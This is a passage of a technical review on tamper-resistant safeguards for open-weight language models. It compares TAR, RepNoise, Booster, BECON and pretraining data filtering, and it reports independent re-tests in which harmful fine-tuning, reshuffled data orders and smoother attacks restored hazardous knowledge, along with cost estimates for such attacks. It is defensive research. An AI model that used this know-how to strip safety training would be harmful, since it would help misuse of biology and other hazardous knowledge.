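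Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that the early checkpoints on a cost curve don't show the least training that an attack needs. The learning rate rises gradually over the first 337 steps, which include 15 of the 21 checkpoints. An attacker who planned a short run would raise the rate sooner and might do more damage in the same number of steps.

A long curve can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Each curve comes from a single seed, and all of them use the same harmful dataset. After step 1,125 the attacker sees only repeated examples, so the curves show the effect of longer training but not of more data. The ability questions use the same kind of letter comparison that failed to show how badly TAR damaged the model's writing.

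### TamperTest's single score

Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce the whole course of an attack to one number. At step $t$, safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other sets of questions. Their product is the tamper resistance score, and the tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds up this score over an attack of $T$ steps:

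$$\text{TRS}(t)=\text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t),\qquad \text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

The reported values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the attack, or the integral divided by $T$. The researchers run four attacks of 500 steps each and estimate the integral from measurements before each attack and after every 100 steps.

The TRI multiplies safety by capability at each step because a model needs both at the same time. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5. Multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but the TRI would be zero because the model was never both safe and capable.

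This suits a developer who wants a model to stay safe and useful whatever anyone does to it. It suits self-destruction badly, as these invented results show:

| State of the attacked model | WMDP accuracy | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still safe and capable | 25% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Harmful and capable | 70% | 65% | 0.20 |
| Ruined by the attack | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |

The third row scores slightly lower than the second, where the attacker has won, even though its self-destruction defence has worked as intended. TamperBench would reject the ruined model as a failed attack. A developer who relies on self-destruction therefore shouldn't use the TRI to choose between defences.

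The TRI also measures how safe a model is, which isn't the same as how well it resists change. Suppose a model has no safeguard, so an attack has no removed knowledge to restore, and the model stays at 60% on WMDP and 80% on capability throughout. It would score 0.32, about as high as the best defended model in the study.

Small differences in TRI mean little. Each accuracy comes from only 100 questions, and halving the batch size (the number of texts per training step) changed the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 0.022. That is more than four times the gap between this model, at 0.316, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training, at 0.321. The comparison also lacks a proper baseline, since the defended model is based on Llama 3 and the undefended one is Llama 3.1. TAR's TRI is 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text, but TAR ranks last with either figure.

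### How much of the removed knowledge came back

For knowledge removal, a developer can also calculate how much of the effect an attack reversed. If "original" is the accuracy before unlearning, "pre" the accuracy after unlearning and "post" the accuracy after the attack, then

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{\text{original}-\text{pre}}$$

Tamirisa and colleagues don't report this share, but it follows from their average WMDP biology scores for TAR and RMU:

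$$\text{TAR: }\frac{35.2-28.1}{70.5-28.1}\approx 17\%\qquad\qquad \text{RMU: }\frac{64.9-31.2}{70.5-31.2}\approx 86\%$$

The two models scored similarly before the attacks, at 28.1% and 31.2%, but the attacks reversed most of RMU's unlearning and only about a sixth of TAR's. These shares are calculated from scores averaged over many attacks. If the most effective attack on TAR left the model at 60%, that attack would have reversed 75% of the unlearning.

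The 22% given earlier for TAR is how much of the original model's margin over guessing remained after the attacks. Unlike the share recovered, it includes knowledge that unlearning never removed. A developer could report both measures, since a method that removes very little leaves little for an attack to recover. When a method has removed nothing, the share recovered is meaningless. One baseline for chemistry scored 47.8% before unlearning, 50.0% after it and 45.7% after the attacks, for which the formula gives 195%.

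### What the scores can and can't establish

All these calculations depend on the underlying tests. Because WMDP is a proxy, a recovered score shows that the safeguard failed, but not that the model could help someone make a weapon. A very low score can also mislead. In TamperTest, the TAR model's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. This is probably because many of its answers didn't name an option in a form the scoring program could read. Hossain and colleagues found this problem on MMLU-Pro, where the same model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. When another language model read the answers instead, the score rose from 18% to 24%. Developers should therefore count unreadable answers separately, because they are evidence of damage to the model rather than of safety.

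Tests of refusal have a different weakness. StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, not on whether their instructions would work, so fluent nonsense can get a high score. A lower score also doesn't always mean that a model refuses more often. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and one with eight billion weights averaged 0.84, even though they refused about equally often, because the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

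Scores also depend on the judge. For attacks on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average malicious score was 0.85 with a general-purpose judge and 0.76 with a smaller model trained to imitate its scores. Other harm tests agree only partly with StrongREJECT. The changes that tampering causes in their scores and in StrongREJECT's have correlations from 0.54 to 0.71. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the quality of the answers would make results easier to interpret, and someone should read a sample of the answers. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models and sorted them into refusals, direct replies, continuations of the prompt and incoherent text. For dangerous subjects, an expert would have to judge whether the content is correct.

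General ability is an imperfect measure of the skills an attacker can use. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in MMLU-Pro scores were uncorrelated with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A model could therefore meet TamperBench's limit despite losing the abilities that matter for misusing biology, or fail it despite keeping them. When a safeguard concerns one field, the developer should also test practical skill in that field.

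A comparison of three attacks shows why steps are a poor unit of cost:

| Attack | Steps | Texts per step | Texts in total, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperTest | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| One of the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues reran | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| Cost curves | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |

The cost-curve attack has more than three times as many steps as the attack on TAR but processes fewer than half as many texts. The texts also differ in length, and a step on a model with 70 billion weights takes roughly nine times as much computation as the same step on one with eight billion. Counting tokens accounts for the number and length of the texts, but Zloczower and colleagues note that models split text into tokens differently and that token counts don't measure computation.

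The stated attack budget should include the batch size, the number of tokens, the model's size, the processor time and the training runs used to find the attack. If it takes 40 trials to find settings that work, the first attacker needs 40 training runs, but anyone who later learns those settings needs only one.

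## What independent tests found

Researchers have re-tested these defences under conditions the developers did not choose. Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' own attacks with small changes, Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack on each model, and Zloczower and colleagues ran one kind of attack for much longer than usual. In each study, the attacks removed most of the protection.

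### The same attacks with the data reshuffled

Qi and colleagues chose to test TAR and representation noising (RepNoise) in their paper on durability because the developers of both had clearly stated which attackers they meant to stop and what would count as failure. RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and others published in 2024, pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence, so Qi and colleagues mostly used learning rates within the range the developers had tested.

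Qi and colleagues re-tested the released model with the developers' own code, data and harmfulness classifier. They changed only the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the original chat model was after the same attack. When they replaced the developers' code with a widely used training library, the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

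For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks on the second release of the biology model, again running each five times. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. Those figures also fell within the range of the new runs. However, the best run of every attack passed 60%, compared with about 70% for the model before unlearning. The published figures were accurate, but an attacker who tried a few more times would have done much better.

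After small changes to make training smoother, the attack succeeded far more consistently than the original version. A LoRA attack that had largely broken TAR in the developers' own tests did so again in independent tests.

### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the data matters. A software fault had hidden this by making their tests repeat data orders from training. The RepNoise tests had used a single fixed order, so neither RepNoise nor Tamirisa and colleagues' defence had been tested against a realistic range of attacks.

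The first version of their paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims only that the attacker's loss stays high for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, regardless of the order of the data, and reports that results vary at 1,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't contradict this reply, but other results do. Rosati and colleagues, whose lead author also developed RepNoise, trained defended models on hazardous biology until they scored above 60% on WMDP or the attack had run for 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps at four learning rates, or the final accuracy where a model didn't pass 60% at the lowest rate.

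| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | reached 56% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | reached 47% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | reached 46% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | reached 44% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | reached 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The attack took roughly three to seven times as many steps on TAR as on the undefended model. But at every rate except the lowest, the average attack on TAR passed 60% in fewer than 130 steps. The 500-step figure therefore applies to the developers' set of attacks, not to fine-tuning in general. Gradient difference, an older and much simpler method, delayed the attack about as long as TAR, although its results varied widely between runs.

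### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models in less depth, all from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families and with up to eight billion weights. Five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the defences' developers.

Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one of TamperBench's nine attacks. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after the most effective attack on each. Each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so the high scores didn't depend on a single attack. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. After a LoRA attack, Qwen3 models scored 0.81 with eight billion weights and 0.86 with 32 billion, while Llama 3 models scored 0.83 with eight billion and 0.93 with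 70 billion.

Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on resistance either. In the Qwen3 family, models with the developer's full training usually ended up less harmful than their base versions. In the Llama family, the fully trained models usually ended up more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Qi and colleagues had also found a loss of ability. Part of the drop in the worst-case score may therefore come from the model writing worse rather than refusing more.

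CRL, an extension of representation rerouting, kept the original model's ability and gave some protection against fine-tuning that accidentally makes a model more harmful. After fine-tuning on harmless text, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both models averaged 0.85.

Because a released model may not show a defence at its best, Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven (Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune) changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers,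 cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but the average harm score after attack was still at least 0.70.

SDD failed even though TamperBench limits how much ability an attacked model can lose, which favours self-destruction defences. The search evidently found attacks that made the model harmful without causing the collapse that SDD relies on.

The defences did better against the weak LoRA attack. Tuning Booster lowered its harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and tuning a version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to the model's abilities in five cases out of six. Hossain and colleagues tuned each defence against the attack they then used to test it, which favoured the defences. Still, the results suggest that such methods can help a developer worried about contaminated data, even though none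 of them stopped a full-strength attack.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues deliberately tested an attacker with no special skill. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models, then fine-tuned each defended model on the same harmful data at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They did not include TAR. For four of the defences, they chose the settings that best combined low harm with high ability, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

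All 72 models were more harmful after three passes through the data than at release, with the StrongREJECT score rising by 0.372 on average. Individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so comparing the models with undefended ones is more informative than counting how many became more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made almost no difference to the final score, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and 0.528 for the undefended one. In most runs, harm began to rise during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

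Attacks that made a model more harmful did not always make it less capable. With Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-Chat at the highest learning rate, harm rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and accuracy on general questions also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%. VAA's developers designed it to keep the model safe, but its result on Qwen3-8B was closer to what a self-destruction defence aims for. Harm peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on general questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

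VAA on Zephyr-7B was the exception. VAA trains the model to refuse despite small changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the group of safety examples the model handles worst. Harm on Zephyr never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate tested. However, the defended model was much weaker from the start, with 42.5% accuracy on general questions compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. VAA also failed on Llama-3.1, so its success on Zephyr is weak evidence of how it would do on a new model. Zloczower and colleagues note that the attack lasted only three passes and that a longer one might defeat VAA.

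*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes between resistance to new examples of a familiar kind and resistance to a different kind of harmful data. For instance, a defence built with toxic text might face an attacker who trains on answers to dangerous questions. Zloczower and colleagues tested only the first, easier kind of resistance, since they took the harmful examples for building defences from the same public collection as the attack data, though not the same examples. The defences' failures are more serious because the attack data was of a familiar kind.

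### Huge gradients at the start of an attack

Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and gradient size at each step to see why TAR stopped some attacks and not others. When TAR stopped an attack, the gradient was enormous for the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that the model breaks. TAR's training would naturally lead to this, because it favors weights that make nearly random predictions after an attack.

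This explanation fits two other findings. The same attack could fail with one data order and succeed with another, which is expected if the outcome depended on a few highly disruptive early steps. When hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, the model's ordinary abilities were low too. TAR may therefore work partly as a self-destruction defence, although its developers designed it to keep the attacked model from regaining hazardous knowledge.

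Qi and colleagues designed a smoother attack that avoids the jump and therefore the damage. Under this attack, the loss fell steadily to near zero and the hazardous knowledge largely returned. Instability probably doesn't fully explain TAR's resistance, though. At the lowest learning rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, where each step moves the weights least, TAR still held accuracy to 31%, while the other defended models in the table reached at least 44%.

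Research on image classifiers had a similar problem. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described defences that appeared strong because they obfuscated gradients. A standard attack follows the gradient to find a hostile image. If the gradient is missing, random or misleading, the attack fails, but hostile images still exist and an attacker who searches another way can find them. Carlini also co-wrote the durability paper, in which he and his colleagues note that slight changes to attacks have kept defeating published image defences for a decade.

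TAR's early gradients have much the same effect. They misdirect a standard attack, but fine-tuning can still recover the hazardous knowledge. The restarts that Mądry and colleagues used for images guard against mistaking this for robustness. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning is to repeat an attack with different seeds, and five repeats were enough to expose the problem in TAR.

### Knowledge that was still there

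Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences had removed harmful knowledge and abilities from the models, by fine-tuning them on unrelated data. The TAR model largely recovered its WMDP accuracy after training on biology texts from its retain set. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions.

The RepNoise result is clearer than the TAR result. TAR's retain set contained biology texts from just outside the restricted field, and WMDP tests knowledge related to hazards rather than knowledge of the hazards themselves, so some of the recovery in the TAR test could be new learning. New learning is unlikely to explain most of the recovery, because the texts were chosen for not belonging in the forget set.

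If the biology knowledge is still in the weights, the attacker only has to undo whatever suppresses it, instead of training the model on biology. Undoing the suppression can take tens or hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

### A short simulation and a fixed model

Zloczower and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that every defence they surveyed establishes some property of the model at or near the released weights, and nothing maintains that property once an attacker starts changing the weights. Vaccine and VAA train the model to stay safe under small changes, but an attacker can make large ones. RepNoise disrupts the activations the model has at release, but fine-tuning can build new ones. SEAM makes the gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions at the released weights, but both gradients change as the weights move. CTRAP simulates one step of an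 attack and TAR simulates 64, but an attack may go on for thousands.

TAR's own results support this account, because longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. Simulating even longer attacks, however, would require far more training from the developer than from an attacker. TAR's developers computed 48,000 simulated steps and got about 500 steps of consistent protection in their own tests, or roughly 96 steps of training for each step of delay. If that ratio held, resisting 10,000 steps would take nearly a million simulated ones. The developer does have to do this training only once, however many people attack the model.

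An attacker can also see the defence before deciding how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues cite a remark from research on image attacks that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A durable defence therefore has to withstand longer training than its developer tested.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines a model as weakly resistant if it stays acceptably safe for $T$ steps. The re-tests show that $T$ depends on the attack. With the safety limit set at 60% on WMDP, $T$ for TAR ranged from about 66 steps to more than 510, depending on the learning rate. A developer who states a number of steps has to say which attacks it applies to.

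### Theories of why fine-tuning can be slowed but not stopped

Some defences aim openly at delay, and for these there is a partial theory. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) works it out for a simple case, in which a fixed linear function turns inputs into features and the attacker trains only a final linear layer. The developer wants features that make the harmful task harder to learn than it would be from the raw inputs, while other tasks stay easy. The theory measures difficulty by the condition number

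$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the harmful loss. The steepest direction limits how large a step the attacker can take without overshooting, and steps of that size make slow progress along the flattest direction. For gradient descent with a suitable learning rate on a bowl-shaped loss, a standard result is

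$$\|\theta_t-\theta_*\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the attacker's solution. The right-hand side halves about every 7 steps when κ = 10 and about every 693 steps when κ = 1,000.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out a weakness in this argument. The formula gives an upper limit on the remaining distance. A large κ means that the attacker might be slow, but the attacker could still be fast. To guarantee a delay, the developer needs a lower limit, and Nguyen and colleagues derive one. For small learning rates η it has the form

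$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t+1}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)\ -\ c(\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t-i}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2$$

The left side is how far the attacker's loss still is from its minimum $\mathcal{L}_*$. The first term on the right stays large for longer when κ is large. For every step, the second term subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the gradient and, through $c(\eta)$, with the learning rate. A lasting delay therefore requires small gradients along the attacker's whole path as well as a large κ. More steps and a higher learning rate both weaken the guarantee, which matches what the re-tests found.

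Another of their results implies that the attacker never gets completely stuck. Under the same assumptions, the gradient satisfies

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)$$

The gradient can't be zero while the harmful loss is above its minimum. A developer can make the gradient smaller by reducing $\sigma_{\min}$, but only a perfectly flat direction would stop the attacker, and the theory excludes that case. These results assume a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses all the data at every step. Neither assumption holds for a language model, so the results explain the erosion but don't prove that it must happen.

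Nguyen and colleagues built a defence, BECON, on this analysis. It penalises the fall in harmful loss after one small step, much as Booster does, and also tries to increase the condition number, κ. Computing the curvature of a large model would take too much computation, so they estimate it from gradients on small groups of harmful examples, then raise the largest of these gradients and lower the smallest. In a test where 20% of the attacker's data was harmful, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Increasing κ alone lowered this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone lowered it to 10.4%, and doing both lowered it to 3.7%. These results support the claim that a large κ isn't enough.

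BECON's protection also did not last when the attacker fine-tuned only on harmful data. The next table gives the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through that data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
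| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

The three defences delayed the attack by very different amounts but ended within four points of each other. Raising the learning rate had the same effect as training for longer, and all three were between 54% and 57% at the highest rate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and that the same may be true of other current defences. Their tables don't include an undefended model, so they don't show whether an attack on one would also level off at about 55%.

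Rosati and colleagues prove a limit for defences that make the loss very steep. They show that, under standard assumptions about the network, a developer can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing the model's answers only by changing its weight matrices. The quantity that matters is the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. If $M$ is the largest such value in the defended model, an attacker who is willing to make the model about $k$ times larger can reduce it to

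$$M^{1/k}$$

When $M$ is one million, $k=2$ reduces it to 1,000 and $k=3$ reduces it to 100. If a developer squares $M$ to one trillion, the attacker only needs to double $k$. The defence can therefore grow enormously while the effort needed to defeat it grows slowly.

Tests on a model with 360 million weights showed the same pattern. Undoing the defence required a model about four times as large when Rosati and colleagues multiplied the chosen singular values by 100,000, and about ten times as large when they multiplied them by ten million. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases might deter someone with a single graphics card and a large model, but not an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars.

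Rosati and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence on harmful data. The proof covers only defences that slow convergence through steepness, and nobody has shown that TAR or RepNoise slows it that way. For those two defences this matters little in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate defeated both.

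## Other ways to protect open weights, and deciding on a release

Adversarial training against fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous material and tries to stop attackers from recovering it. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can also remove that material from the pretraining data, the huge collection of text that a model learns from first.

### Filtering the pretraining data

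O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and left texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

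The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, many of them harmless. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 5.0%.

The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

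In the first test, the filtered models showed less knowledge than the unfiltered model but more than models treated with representation rerouting, which the paper calls circuit breaking. In the second, they scored at chance. Filtering had no visible effect on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or exam questions outside biology, whereas TAR lowered exam scores by about ten points and removed much of its models' ability to write. But these were fairly weak models that had not been trained for conversation, so filtering could still cause small losses in a leading model.

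O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget-set documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Hazardous knowledge came back much more slowly in the filtered models than in those with representation rerouting, with or without latent adversarial training. The researchers put the advantage at more than tenfold, a figure that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats. They left out TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate, so the study doesn't compare filtering with training against simulated fine-tuning.

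Protection that resists "up to" 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may also have weakened by the end. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the lost performance.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set. When the prompt included the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Filtering therefore does little against someone who connects the model to a search tool. The researchers point out that this person could use the search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

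Representation rerouting covers this gap because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with rerouting did badly on these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining rerouting with filtering also gave better protection against prompts that contain worked examples and against attacks on the activations, but it added little or nothing against fine-tuning. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination the researchers tried.

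The researchers also mixed false biology into the final phase of training, expecting misinformation to protect the models better than ignorance would. But it slowed relearning only slightly at best, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

### Why filtering does more for knowledge than for refusal

Suppressed knowledge comes back quickly because it is still in the weights. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to supply them in the fine-tuning data and train until the model learns them.

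Representation rerouting quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, even though this harmless text contains little of the biology in question. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee a slow recovery, and they report that the advantage of filtering can vanish in short attacks. If they are right, the 10,000-step figure applies to particular attacks on particular models, not to filtering in general.

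Refusal is different because there is no separate body of text to remove. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to follow instructions and write clearly, skills it learns from almost all of its training data and needs for almost all of its work. For example, a model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

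Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about when filtering works. It has worked when it removed whole fields of science or engineering, and has failed for toxicity, refusal and some narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

Partial filtering may also have no effect. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology data and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not reduced in this way, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. A model can still learn plenty from the data that remains, so this result is little evidence about the effect of removing a subject entirely.

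Filtering could make refusal harder to teach, since a model might need to recognise a subject to decline questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, comparing the removal of whole documents from the training data with hiding only the medical words and phrases. The models were then trained to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words and phrases hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. Removing whole documents produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but may have to filter words and phrases rather than whole documents.

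### What an attack costs

Compute is the easiest part of an attack to price. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* therefore took about

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx1.3\times10^{19}$$

operations. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a processor widely used for AI, runs at about a third of its top speed and rents for $4 an hour. At that rate the attack would take some ten hours and cost about $40. Their own estimate, based on the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, is about $50.

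That is half a cent per step. If the steps were the same size, the 500 steps that TAR's developers claim it can withstand would cost $2.50. Two defenses can therefore withstand very different numbers of steps and both be cheap to remove.

An attacker may spend more on data than on compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that a good set of hazardous texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because it also paid for exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. For their own attack, O'Brien and colleagues used texts from a collection that researchers can apply to download. But truly dangerous information may be much harder to find than the material in WMDP.

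In some fields, the data that a filter removes is available for free. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which predict missing parts of a protein much as a language model predicts words, and left proteins from viruses out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. That figure leaves out the cost of finding the protein sequences, and the researchers considered this reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public.

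### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model. With the same number of tokens, the $50 attack would cost about $5,000 on a model with 700 billion weights. The evidence is mixed on whether attacking a larger model also takes more tokens.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the computation needed to restore performance on one group of viral proteins. A model with 150 million weights needed about 0.3 to 0.4 billion billion operations, one with 650 million needed 4.1 to 4.6, and the one with three billion needed 14 to 24. From the smallest model to the middle one, computation grew faster than model size, so the middle model needed more tokens as well as more computation per token. From the middle model to the largest, computation grew roughly in line with model size, and the range is too wide to show whether the number of tokens changed.

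Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Resistance to fine-tuning fell faster with size in unlearned models than in filtered ones, so filtering's relative advantage grew. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo word-level filtering as to undo RMU. Undoing document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

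In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as negative examples. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Unlike TAR, this method involves no simulated attack. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

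| Weights | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the number of tokens stayed about the same or fell slightly as models grew. With suppression, it rose more than fivefold, to about 20 times the number for filtering alone. Suppression added little loss on general text, but it also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject they were meant to keep. The researchers used gentler suppression for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

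The absolute numbers are still tiny. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on one H100. All these models are also far smaller than leading open-weight models, so extending the trends to hundreds of billions of weights is guesswork.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

The case for partial protection is that most people won't make much effort to misuse a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although it raises concerns about highly motivated attackers. Making safeguards harder to remove could deter some of those who would otherwise try. It could also allow more time for other defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

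The reply is that only one person has to succeed, because anyone can copy the result. People already share models that have been altered to stop them refusing requests. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of one tool for removing safeguards said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

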